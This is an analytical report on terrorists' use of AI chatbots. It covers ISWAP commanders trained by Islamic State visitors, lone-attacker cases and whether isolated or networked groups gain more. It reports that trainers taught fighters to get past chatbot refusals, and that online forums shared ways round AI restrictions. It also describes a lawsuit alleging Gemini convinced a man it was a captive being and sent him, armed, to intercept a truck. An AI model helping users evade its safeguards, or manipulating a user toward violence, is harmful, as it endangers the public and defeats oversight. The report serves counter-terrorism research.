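Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria began in 2009. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced some 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The group's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), Islamic State's affiliate in the region, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

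### The people Juelich interviewed

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Such people rarely discuss their methods with outsiders, and Juelich told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that almost a decade of work on the group had made the interviews possible.

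News accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) places them in 2025 and 2026. The later dates are more likely. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, published in July 2026, also dates the interviews to the past year. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an Agence France Presse story based on an interview with Juelich, dates the AI use to 2023 and 2024, though one person could describe 2025. Small Wars Journal may have mistaken the dates of the AI use for the dates of the interviews. So most interviewees were probably recalling events from at least several months earlier, involving models that are now long out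 of date.

It is also unclear how many of the 27 knew much about AI. France 24 writes that more than 20 described how the group used AI, but Al Jazeera's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026) says about ten, which may refer to something narrower. The study could therefore rest on far fewer witnesses to AI use than its 57 interviews suggest, partly because some people were interviewed more than once.

### Trainers who came to the camps

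Former ISWAP members said that foreign jihadists came to train them in person several times between 2023 and 2025, and repeatedly named Islamic State as the source of the training. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers, whom the Nigerians called "the white guys", used a projector to show how chatbots worked. One former commander said he first saw the logo of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at that session, as Chow reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026).

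The trainers handed out laptops with encryption software, helped set up accounts and paid subscriptions, and taught commanders how to question a chatbot and get past a refusal. Afterwards, members could ask the trainers what to do when a chatbot would not answer. The students on the Shumukh forum had nobody to ask once their explosives instructor disappeared. JAS members also described AI training, but from different jihadist contacts.

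The trainers brought equipment and accounts, and they knew how to deal with refusals. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander told Juelich. This help probably mattered more than basic instruction, since hundreds of millions of people have learned to use chatbots without a course. The trainers also came from an organisation that ISWAP's leaders respected, which may have persuaded them to take the technology seriously. Small Wars Journal reports that the leadership came to value AI highly and put people and money into it.

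### Questions up, answers down

Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. ASIS International reports that the units had five to 20 members, though a former JAS commander described a 23-person unit that worked in a solar-powered room. According to Al Jazeera, members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. The units put questions to chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, trained commanders and managed subscriptions on several platforms.

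Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the unit, which sent back an answer. Leaders limited access to trusted and trained people to keep control. Bomb-makers had more direct access and often kept a laptop beside them so they could return to the chatbot whenever they got stuck.

RAND's account of organisational learning separates acquiring knowledge from interpreting it, and the units helped with both. An experienced bomb-maker can recognise a bad answer about a bomb more easily than the novices in Hong's laboratory trial could recognise one about DNA. The units therefore brought to the chatbot the absorptive capacity that the trials of novices deliberately left out.

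They also helped with distribution and storage. HSToday notes that a capability built on staff, devices, payments and rules lasts longer than one member's knowledge. But the units relied on Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria for help with accounts and payments, so losing those contacts could disrupt the work. A few rooms of specialists are also easier to destroy than knowledge spread among hundreds of fighters.

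Restricted access also means that a fighter whose weapon jams has to describe the fault to somebody who was not there, who then describes it to a chatbot. Some detail will get lost each time.

It also makes the interviews harder to interpret, because someone who sent up a question and got a good answer could not easily tell whether the advice came from the chatbot or from the engineer who typed the question. Interviewees may have credited AI with some of their colleagues' expertise.

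### What former members credited to AI

Former members described using AI before, during and after attacks. Before an attack, it helped them identify captured military equipment, learn to use and maintain it, and fix weapons that did not work. This is largely explicit knowledge, much of it already in manuals, but a group that has just seized an unfamiliar weapon may not know which manual to look for. It is plausible that AI helped here, and it probably saved time more often than it let the groups do something they otherwise could not.

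One former fighter said that after his group sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, AI helped it learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes more sense. Small, well-coordinated units are a standard idea in military writing, and losing 60 people would have given commanders a strong reason to reconsider anyway. AI may have helped them reach the conclusion sooner. His account concerns losses, so it does not show that the smaller units won more often.

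Others said that AI had made their bombs more powerful. A former JAS commander recalled that the explosions had been smaller "but then they studied it" and got advice from AI. A commander could easily notice a bigger explosion, but it would be harder to judge the cause, particularly if other people did the work, as the word "they" suggests. More practice or better materials could have had the same effect.

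Google disputes that its model, Gemini, gave dangerous help. A spokesman told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed Juelich's work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in saying so, but its claim and the interviewees' could both be true, because an answer too vague to help a beginner may be enough for an experienced bomb-maker. Google's statement also covers only Gemini, while former members also named ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

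The most novel reported use of AI is reviewing attacks afterward. Former members said they asked AI what had gone wrong and how to improve. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argued that most militant groups review their performance only after a crisis. If a chatbot makes such reviews quick and easy, groups might do them routinely. The reviews' value would still depend on honest reports, and a commander whose mistake caused a defeat has a strong incentive to blame something else.

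### Jumping the trenches

The best-documented example began with trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. ISWAP fighters attacking on motorcycles got stuck at the trenches, where soldiers could shoot them. Members had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, so they asked a chatbot how to do it. Dexter Ingram, a former State Department official who worked on counter-terrorism, adds in *The handler was the app* that mechanics tuned the motorcycles, riders practised on trenches they had dug themselves, and the fighters went on to take the base.

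According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If these 26 were all the riders who tried, about seven in ten died.

According to the Washington Examiner, a former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training is a poor example of this. The chatbot supplied steps, but riders still had to practise the jumps, and most of those in the reported figures died doing so. Perhaps more would have died without the advice, but nobody recorded how riders fared without it. The group also had the idea before it consulted AI, and films of motorcycle stunts are easy to find.

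The episode depended on things a chatbot could not provide. ISWAP had mechanics, somewhere to dig practice trenches, and commanders willing to lose 18 people to train eight. Most people planning an attack in a Western city have none of these. The request also looked harmless, as Juelich pointed out to eNCA. A safeguard that refused to explain motorcycle jumps would mostly affect people with harmless reasons for asking, such as stunt riders.

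### How much AI helped

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise not have happened. Ingram points out that the evidence is testimony, not server logs, and does not prove that the fighters became more lethal. The report does suggest, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that several improvements at once, such as better recruitment, intelligence and communication, could enable complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". It is plausible that small gains add up in this way, but the interviews do not establish that this happened in Nigeria.

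The interviewees may also have overrated AI. The factions' leaders had invested in it, so members had reason to report good results to them, as Aum's scientists did to Asahara. Former members remained enthusiastic after leaving. People also tend to remember answers that worked and forget those that did not, and the interviews could not include fighters who died after following bad advice.

Estimating uplift also requires a baseline, and Boko Haram's was high. It had internet access, foreign contacts and commanders with years of combat experience. Juelich told eNCA that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. That is a real gain over a web search. The gain over an experienced comrade, who can also give instructions and answer questions, would be smaller and would come mostly from the chatbot being available at any time and on any subject. Graig Klein,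 a terrorism researcher, similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" for capabilities that groups already have in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026).

Boko Haram's attacks increased in 2025 after a period of relative decline. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) counted more than 300 incidents in northeast Nigeria and the Lake Chad region in the first half of the year, and reported that ISWAP had overrun at least 16 military bases. The timing fits a group that had spent 2023 and 2024 learning to use AI.

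The better-coordinated attacks that former members credited to AI may also have other explanations. ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* reports that spying generally came before the factions' attacks, and that both factions had specialists who gathered information. allAfrica's *Boko Haram Is Back, and Nigeria's IDP Return Policy Is in Trouble* describes ISWAP attacking bases on foot at night and using drones, roadside bombs and feints. These tactics resemble the attacks the former members described, but a capable guerrilla army could have worked them out without AI. Samuel also blames weaknesses in the Nigerian military's response.

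Both factions took up AI and both attacked more boldly in 2025, so comparing them doesn't help to separate these explanations. A better test would be possible if some ISWAP commanders attended the training sessions in 2023 and others at least a year later. Researchers could then compare how their units did in between, counting failed attacks and ISWAP's own deaths as well as successes. The comparison would need to account for each unit's record before the training, because the leaders probably sent their best commanders first.

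The models that former members described also date from 2023 and 2024. AI companies told the Times that their safeguards had improved since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work now. But the models have become far more capable. Her results may therefore overstate or understate current uplift, because a current model may refuse more often but may also give much better help when it does not refuse.

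Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, and some said the group had considered them. The group's use of AI has remained conventional, and neither faction has acquired chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Interest alone did little to help Aum, but a group that trusts a chatbot's advice on bombs may also trust it when it makes a much harder project sound feasible.

### A skill that came through old contacts

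Outside observers largely missed what ISWAP was doing. GNET (June 2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited ISWAP's use of it to edit videos and written messages. By then, according to Juelich's interviewees, foreign trainers had been visiting for about two years. Researchers can see the propaganda that groups post online, but not a bomb-maker's questions to a chatbot.

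CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that militants tend to be conservative about technology. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks over the past decade, and a group has to weigh complex AI systems against methods it already trusts. Juelich's findings do not contradict this, because a chatbot subscription is cheap and Boko Haram used chatbots mainly to improve familiar methods, so the group risked little by trying them.

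According to HSToday, Juelich thinks armed groups are learning to use AI through the same kinds of contact that taught them about weapons, drones and tactics. Al-Qaeda's African affiliates, for example, reportedly trained some Boko Haram members long before chatbots appeared. Outside jihadists also helped with AI, but this time ISWAP's instructors came to Nigeria.

Someone who learns to use a chatbot can ask it about captured weapons one week and motorcycles the next, whereas someone who learns to build one kind of bomb has to find another teacher to learn something else. A short visit for chatbot training can therefore be useful for much longer, provided that the answers are good and the group has people who can act on them.

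The evidence for this route is stronger than the evidence for the results. Several former members described the sessions, the equipment and the people who brought them, and they could remember a visit from foreigners more reliably than they could judge why an explosion was bigger. The two factions also described separate sources. But the interviews cover only one country. Juelich infers that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" because Islamic State runs its affiliates as an integrated network, which is sensible, but she did not observe it.

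Extremists also learn to use AI online. Al Jazeera reports that Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a technical forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to use AI and get past its restrictions. DW describes extremists on Telegram sharing their chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of subscriptions. Such channels could pass on much of what the visiting trainers taught. Forum members had trouble telling good bomb-making advice from bad, and they may have the same trouble with advice on AI. But tips about chatbots are much safer to test than tips about explosives, so online learners may do better with AI.

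The trainers also make it harder to estimate what AI added. Without AI, Islamic State could still have sent people to teach ISWAP tactics or bomb-making directly, as jihadist groups had done for decades. The uplift for ISWAP is therefore the difference between a visit that taught its commanders to use AI and a visit that taught them something else, not the difference between AI and a search engine. Nobody has tried to estimate this difference.

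## Lone attackers and small cells who used chatbots

ISWAP's leaders had engineers to judge a chatbot's advice and land to test it on. People who plan an attack alone, or with one or two friends, usually have neither. Police sometimes recover their conversations with chatbots, which gives researchers evidence that Juelich's interviews could not. But only parts of these records are public, and the organisations that count the cases disagree about which to include.

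### What the tallies count

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, used their own database to report a notable rise during the year in plots and attacks that people planned with AI. People used AI to learn about subjects from secrecy to explosives, to get step-by-step guidance, and to make images of the attack they had in mind. Guidance might make an attack more likely to succeed, but an image probably would not, although making one might strengthen somebody's resolve. Broekaert and Webber focused mainly on what attackers thought they gained from AI, which may differ from what they did gain.

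Tech Against Terrorism published a larger tally with its benchmark in July 2026. It lists more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tally covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so it can include school shootings with no political aim. The death figure is easy to misread because it counts every victim of an attack, even if the attack would have happened without AI.

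Some counts also define AI use too broadly. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a study by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors extremist media. The study includes the attack that killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 because the attacker owned smart glasses with AI features. According to Broekaert and Clarke, he used them for reconnaissance. An ordinary camera would have been enough for that. If Tech Against Terrorism's tally includes the same attack, the attack accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths counted.

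The New Republic reports a much lower figure from the research network GNET, which has documented at least five cases of lone attackers, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. The counts come from different dates, but differences in definition probably explain much of the gap.

None of these tallies includes an estimate of how many plotters would use a chatbot even if it gave them no help with an attack. European Union countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025, according to ASIS International. If the plotters in half of those cases used chatbots as other people do, for translation, shopping and idle questions, the EU alone would produce more than 20 cases of "AI use" a year. Half is an invented figure, but the example shows that a count could rise simply because chatbots have become common and police have learned to look for them.

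### Use, help and difference

News reports and officials often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **The person used AI.** Chat records or a confession can establish this.
- **AI helped.** An answer affected what the person did and improved it. Showing this takes the answer as well as the question, and evidence about the weapon or plan that resulted.
- **AI made the difference.** The person could not have done as well with the best other help available. This is the claim that matters for uplift.

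The best evidence for the last claim would be a case in which someone got stuck, failed to solve the problem with other sources, asked a chatbot and then succeeded. The public accounts of the cases below don't describe this happening. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) similarly found it hard to determine what AI had contributed to three cases, including the two in Las Vegas and Finland described here.

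### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. He belonged to the Green Berets, an army special forces unit, and had served twice in Afghanistan, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* reports that several days before the explosion he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, how to set them off, and what he could legally buy along his route.

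Sheriff Kevin McMahill called Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT a "game-changer" and said that ChatGPT had helped somebody "build a particular device". The police had good evidence that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it helped him build anything. Nearly a week after the explosion, officials were still unsure what had set it off, so they could not have known whether he had followed ChatGPT's advice.

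The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel, but the limited harm is not clear evidence of bad advice. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the attacker wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone else. The police later described the vehicle as capable of causing mass casualties.

A web search would have answered his questions about shops and laws, though perhaps more slowly. It is less clear whether he needed help with the explosives. Special forces soldiers specialise in different things, so his service does not prove that he knew about explosives, but he had spent years among people who did.

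More evidence may exist. The police published a 78-page report in November 2025, but it reviewed how officers responded, not how Livelsberger had prepared, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, the Defense Department classified his manifesto eight days after the explosion, and the local investigation ended.

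### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and gutted the clinic. He belonged to a fringe movement that opposes having children.

The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites AI chat app records showing that in January Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Three days later Daniel Park, who shared his beliefs and had already sent him supplies, came to stay for two weeks. They spent part of the visit "running experiments" in a garage.

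Park seems to have given Bartkus far more than the chatbot did. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Park had been buying supplies since 2022 and kept handwritten notes on explosives. Relatives said the two men had been visiting each other for at least a year. Bartkus could have asked Park the same questions, and a web search might have answered them too. The chatbot may have helped Bartkus prepare for the visit or given him ideas to test.

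Almost four months passed between the chat and the bombing, and the two men's experiments had probably taught them more than the conversation had. Investigators could not conclusively determine what the bomb contained, so they could not have shown that it followed the chatbot's answers. Park died in custody, KIRO 7 reports, and no court tested the allegations against him. Bartkus clearly used AI, and it may have helped him, but having a friend with supplies and a place to experiment much better explains how he managed to build a bomb.

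### A charge sheet in Delhi and an admission in Sydney

Indian investigators have made a more direct claim about learning. According to reports cited by CSIS, their charge sheet on a November 2025 bombing in Delhi alleges that the main accused used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. Even if the allegation is true, the videos may have taught him more than the chatbot, since participants in Hong's laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource. He also had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, so he may have had people to ask. And learning to make a rocket does not show that ChatGPT contributed to the bomb that exploded.

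The most recent case to reach sentencing involves someone with far less experience. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026) reports that a boy received a three-year community sentence in November 2026 for offences in 2024, when he had just turned 14. He said he had first seen extremist material on TikTok and had used AI for his plans.

The 14-year-old presumably knew very little about carrying out an attack, so a chatbot might have added a lot to what he could learn from a web search, by explaining things at his level and telling him where to start. But he never carried out the attack, and nobody can say whether the plan would have worked. His admission is good evidence that he used a chatbot but weaker evidence that it helped him, since a novice can't easily judge whether a plan has improved.

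### Knives, guns and encouragement

Other cases rest on allegations or on brief official statements.

| Case | Source of the claim | Reported use of a chatbot | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates | Researchers' analysis | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan | Use, and probably help with writing |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | Lawsuit | Operating a gun, timing, and how to attract publicity | Help, if the allegations are true |
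| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026: a mass shooting by an 18-year-old | Lawsuit and later commentary | Planning the attack | Alleged use |
| Montreal, August 2026: police arrested a teenager over a suspected school attack | Police statement | "Potential planning" | Alleged use |

The Florida lawsuit contains the most specific claim of practical help. According to The Decoder, it alleges that the gunman learned from ChatGPT how to load and operate his weapon before the attack. If so, ChatGPT helped him, but he could have learned the same thing from a video or at a shooting range. By contrast, the details of the Montreal case are still secret, according to *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT).

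Technical advice seems to matter even less in the Finnish case, since a stabbing takes almost no instruction. ASIS International reports that the attacker spent months refining his manifesto and plan with a chatbot. That might have kept him interested in an idea he would otherwise have dropped, or it might have delayed the attack. Without the full conversations, researchers can't rule out either possibility.

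A chatbot could also supply the motive for an attack. Ingram describes a lawsuit about Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida with no known ties to extremists. In September 2025 he went armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport. The suit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini had convinced him that it was a captive, conscious being and had told him to stop a truck carrying its robot body. No truck came, and he killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

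The allegations are unproven. If they are true, he would not have set out without AI, but it did nothing to make him a more capable attacker. A test of skill or knowledge would miss such a case.

### Who ends up in the record

The known cases involve people who died, were careless or got caught, and who left their conversations behind. Police could read Livelsberger's and Bartkus's chats after their deaths, but they are much less likely to learn of a competent plotter who left no records, or of someone who gave up because a chatbot refused to help or gave advice that did not work. Counting the undetected plotters might make AI look more useful, and counting the people who gave up might make it look less useful, but nobody knows how many of either there are.

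Conversations with a chatbot can lead to the user's arrest. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) describes a man who received eight years of probation after OpenAI told the FBI about his threats against a former partner. He was not a terrorist, but a terrorist who typed similar things would run the same risk. The uplift from a chatbot could then be negative, as the uplift from Islamic State's remote coaches probably was for some of their followers.

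Companies do not always report what they see. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes an attack that the perpetrator allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not. A change in reporting policy could therefore change the number of foiled plots in the tallies even if plotters' use of chatbots stayed the same.

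Cases also take a long time to become public. The Sydney boy committed his offences in 2024 and was sentenced in November 2026, so the newest court case concerns models that are now about two years old. It is weak evidence of what a 14-year-old could get from a current one.

### Compared with earlier attackers

Bartkus resembles the self-taught bombers of earlier years. Like McVeigh, he had an accomplice and somewhere private to test what he had learned. He used a chatbot for some of the reading, which was the shorter part of his preparation, as it was for Breivik. CSIS points out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and better technical answers solve none of these problems.

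Chatbot use most closely resembles Islamic State's remote coaching when an attacker discusses plans with the chatbot over a long period, as in Finland, though a chatbot has no standing in a militant group. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the secrecy of working alone, so they expect it to increase the number of attempts and the quality of plans. That is plausible, although OpenAI's report to the FBI shows that the secrecy is incomplete.

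By 2017, no coached attack in the United States had killed anyone except the attackers, while Tech Against Terrorism links AI to more than 70 deaths. But its count is worldwide, and a shooting that kills many people is more likely to prompt a search of the attacker's chats than a failed plot is. The New Orleans attacker used a truck and the attackers in Florida and Tumbler Ridge used guns, methods that were in use long before chatbots existed.

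European figures show no surge in attacks either. Attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, the year Broekaert and Webber saw AI use rise. Most of the 2025 cases involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods. The yearly totals are too small and vary too much to rule out a modest effect of AI, but a large one would be hard to miss.

Gill's team, studying convicted terrorists in Britain, counted the offenders who had learned something online separately from the far fewer who had got past an obstacle that way. This suggests a better way to measure how much chatbots help attackers. The chatbot tallies so far mostly resemble the count of offenders who learned something. Researchers with complete chat records from convicted offenders could estimate how many got past an obstacle with a chatbot's help, and check in each case whether the offender had already tried a search engine.

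## Which groups AI helps most: isolated and networked groups compared

Lone plotters and ISWAP's commanders have both used chatbots, but ISWAP is a networked group, meaning it has working ties to other groups, trainers or suppliers. An isolated group has no such ties, however much money or education it has, and may consist of one person.

Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about whether isolated or networked groups gain more from AI. According to the substitution hypothesis, AI fills in for missing teachers, so isolated groups gain more because networked groups already have teachers. According to the complementarity hypothesis, AI multiplies the skill, practice and organisation a group already has, so networked groups gain more because they can act on the advice. Nobody has tested the two against each other with militants. Most of the relevant experiments come from offices and classrooms,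 where economists have asked whether AI helps weak or strong workers more.

### The case for substitution

*Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that few people who want to use a biological weapon know how to make one, and that AI could give them the skills. On this view, most of the danger comes from people who want to use such a weapon but know nobody with the skills to make it. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups do have willing scientists, but that having them does not guarantee success.

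Trials in ordinary workplaces mostly support substitution. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reviews several, including one with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. With AI, the weaker half improved by about 43 per cent and the stronger half by about 17 per cent. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a study in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. It also describes a customer-support assistant trained on successful agents' conversations. Novices gained most from it because it passed on their best colleagues' methods. This is the nearest workplace equivalent to AI replacing a teacher.

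However, the workers in these trials were not isolated. Their employers gave them tools, customers and clear tasks, and a novice agent who received a good answer only had to pass it on. The trials show how much a weak member of a working organisation can gain, but not how much someone without an organisation can.

The percentages also measure each half of the consultants against its own starting point, so they don't show which half gained more in absolute terms. The stronger half would have gained more only if it had started more than 2.5 times as high as the weaker half (0.43 ÷ 0.17), which is unlikely within one firm. But a group with an established bomb workshop could easily start ten times as high as a lone novice. If the same percentages applied, the workshop would gain about four times as much in absolute terms.

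*Verified, not generated* argues that AI narrows gaps between stronger and weaker users when it carries expertise that weaker users lack, or when its answers are reliably good. Gaps widen, or people do worse, when users have to judge the advice themselves. Consultants using AI on a task beyond its ability were less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. Entrepreneurs in Kenya received open-ended advice and had to decide what to act on, and AI did not even out the differences between them. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of many such trials, finds that gains are most consistent on structured tasks and vary more on ambiguous ones. A question about how a captured weapon works has a definite answer, so a novice using AI may do well with it. Advice on planning an attack is closer to the open-ended advice the entrepreneurs received.

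Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested people who had to teach themselves a technical subject, which is close to what an isolated militant does. AI raised their average performance, but neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. The gains depended on how well people questioned the model and filtered and checked its answers. Those who did this poorly gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

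Prior knowledge made no clear difference, which fits neither hypothesis well. Substitution predicts that the people who know least should gain most, and complementarity predicts the opposite. Prior knowledge may have made little difference because the participants were all much like early-career office workers, so their knowledge varied less than it does between a teenager and a veteran bomb-maker. If skill with AI is what matters, a group can acquire it much faster than engineering experience. ISWAP's foreign trainers taught this skill, and an isolated person may pick it up from everyday use.

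### The case for complementarity

RAND's case studies suggest that advice helps most when a group has a safe place to try it out. RAND describes an apparent break point between groups that could experiment away from direct pressure and groups that could not. The Provisional IRA, Hizballah and Aum all had such a place. Aum still failed with biological weapons, so a safe place is not enough, but a group without one can do little with even excellent instructions.

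Many years of working together helped the Provisional IRA's South Armagh cell make fewer mistakes than other units, so the police made fewer arrests there than in any other brigade area. The cell also often introduced new weapons and tactics. A cell like this could use a chatbot's suggestion almost at once, because its members could recognise a good idea and would have a place to try it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same distinction for biological weapons. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical ability still holds them back. Organised groups can turn the same information into capacity by pooling skills and equipment. The review predicts that states and similarly well-resourced groups will gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even modest improvements there could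 matter more in absolute terms. These are forecasts based on a reading of the field, not measurements.

Research on alliances offers some indirect support for the view that AI helps networked groups more. *License to Kill* finds little evidence that having more alliances makes a group deadlier, but it does find that groups deeply embedded in the wider network of alliances kill more people. If the network provides a group with weapons, shelter and experienced people, AI could help it use all three better. But *Allying to Kill* (Horowitz and Potter 2014) finds that groups prefer to ally with the strongest partners they can reach. A weak newcomer may therefore struggle to find a good teacher, and under the substitution hypothesis AI would fill that gap.

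The main objection to complementarity is that skilled groups have less room to improve. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts considered criminals who already had a 60 per cent chance of breaking into a target's systems. Even perfect advice could multiply that chance by at most 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). Some experts still expected AI to give useful help with debugging, while others stressed that it would not remove the target's defences.

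Sponsors can also make an adviser unnecessary. Hizballah's sponsors gave it better weapons when an enemy jammed its radio detonators. The Provisional IRA had to solve the same kind of problem with its own engineers, so AI would have been more useful to it, although both groups were capable.

Experts have much more room to improve on harder tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which virologists answered 22.1 per cent of questions correctly in their own areas of expertise, and the best model answered 43.8 per cent. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, PhD-level biologists scored 1.7 times as high on written plans with the model as without it, while Zhang's novices scored 3.4 times as high on computer tasks with AI. The biologists still gained more than twice as much in absolute terms, at 27 points out of 100 against 12. The tests and models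 differed, so this comparison proves little, but it fits the expectation that beginners gain more in relative terms and experts more in absolute terms.

### Adopters more than pioneers

The comparison also depends on how much organisation a group needs to use AI at all. CSIS describes terrorists as capable adopters of technology more than pioneers, and expects them to rely on commercial and freely available models instead of building their own. These models are cheap and already widely used, so isolated people can get them almost as easily as large groups can.

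Access to AI does not guarantee much benefit. CSIS expects AI to produce "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks, which also need trust, money, coordination and experience. In other words, AI can make up for what a group lacks on simple tasks, but on ambitious ones it mainly helps groups that already have these other resources. CSIS adds that small improvements still matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

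Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, trace how Islamic State adopts new technology. Supporters usually experiment first, and official outlets approve the practice later. Supporters were making propaganda images with AI by about 2023. In June 2025 the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published advice that called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew that description. The advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology, and a later issue of the same publication suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Supporters on a chat server discussed using AI for attacks, but Broekaert and Clarke found more ideas than evidence that anyone had acted on them.

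ISWAP does not fit this bottom-up pattern. Juelich's interviewees described foreign trainers teaching commanders to use chatbots from 2023, two years before the magazine published its banal advice. Broekaert and Clarke worked largely from online material, which would not show training in a Nigerian camp, so both accounts can be true. Isolated supporters seem to have started early but achieved little that researchers can observe, while a networked group received training and put it to use.

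### Four kinds of group

Dividing groups into isolated and networked is too coarse for estimating uplift, because a lone teenager and a wealthy cult can both be isolated. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Ties to trainers or other groups are not a separate attribute, though the six would capture some of their benefits. The table uses both the isolated/networked division and Zhang's attributes.

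| Type | Example | Likely bottleneck | Does AI relieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | The Sydney teenager | Knowing where to start, then doing every task alone | Partly: it can guide and explain, but cannot provide practice or do physical work |
| Small unconnected cell | Mohammad Zaki Amawi's cell in Ohio | Nobody who can judge instructions or train the others | Mostly for judging instructions, little for training |
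| Rich isolated organisation | Aum Shinrikyo | Finding out why its work fails, and putting the right people in charge | Partly: it can offer a second opinion, which leaders may ignore |
| Networked group with territory | Islamic State around Mosul | Losing skilled people, and an enemy that adapts | Slightly: it can help to preserve knowledge, but cannot protect people or workshops |

A lone attacker has to choose a target, gather supplies and carry out the attack without help. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* links this lack of division of labour to the low casualties in lone attacks and to lone attackers' preference for guns over bombs. AI agents can complete long tasks on a computer, so they could take over some of the research and paperwork. They would do little for somebody planning a shooting, which takes little research.

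AI may help a small cell most by removing the need to look for a teacher. Amawi's group asked for help from a former soldier who was working for the FBI. If the men had asked a chatbot instead, they would have avoided that informant, although their conversations might have alerted the company running it. They would still have lacked practice, which might have kept them harmless.

Rich, isolated groups are the hardest to assess. They can buy equipment and give people years to work, so one missing piece of knowledge may be all that holds them back. But Aum's main problems included haste and a leader whom nobody dared contradict. A chatbot could help such a group a great deal if its main problem is a lack of knowledge, but very little if the problem is poor management. Outsiders could rarely tell which it was until the group had succeeded or failed.

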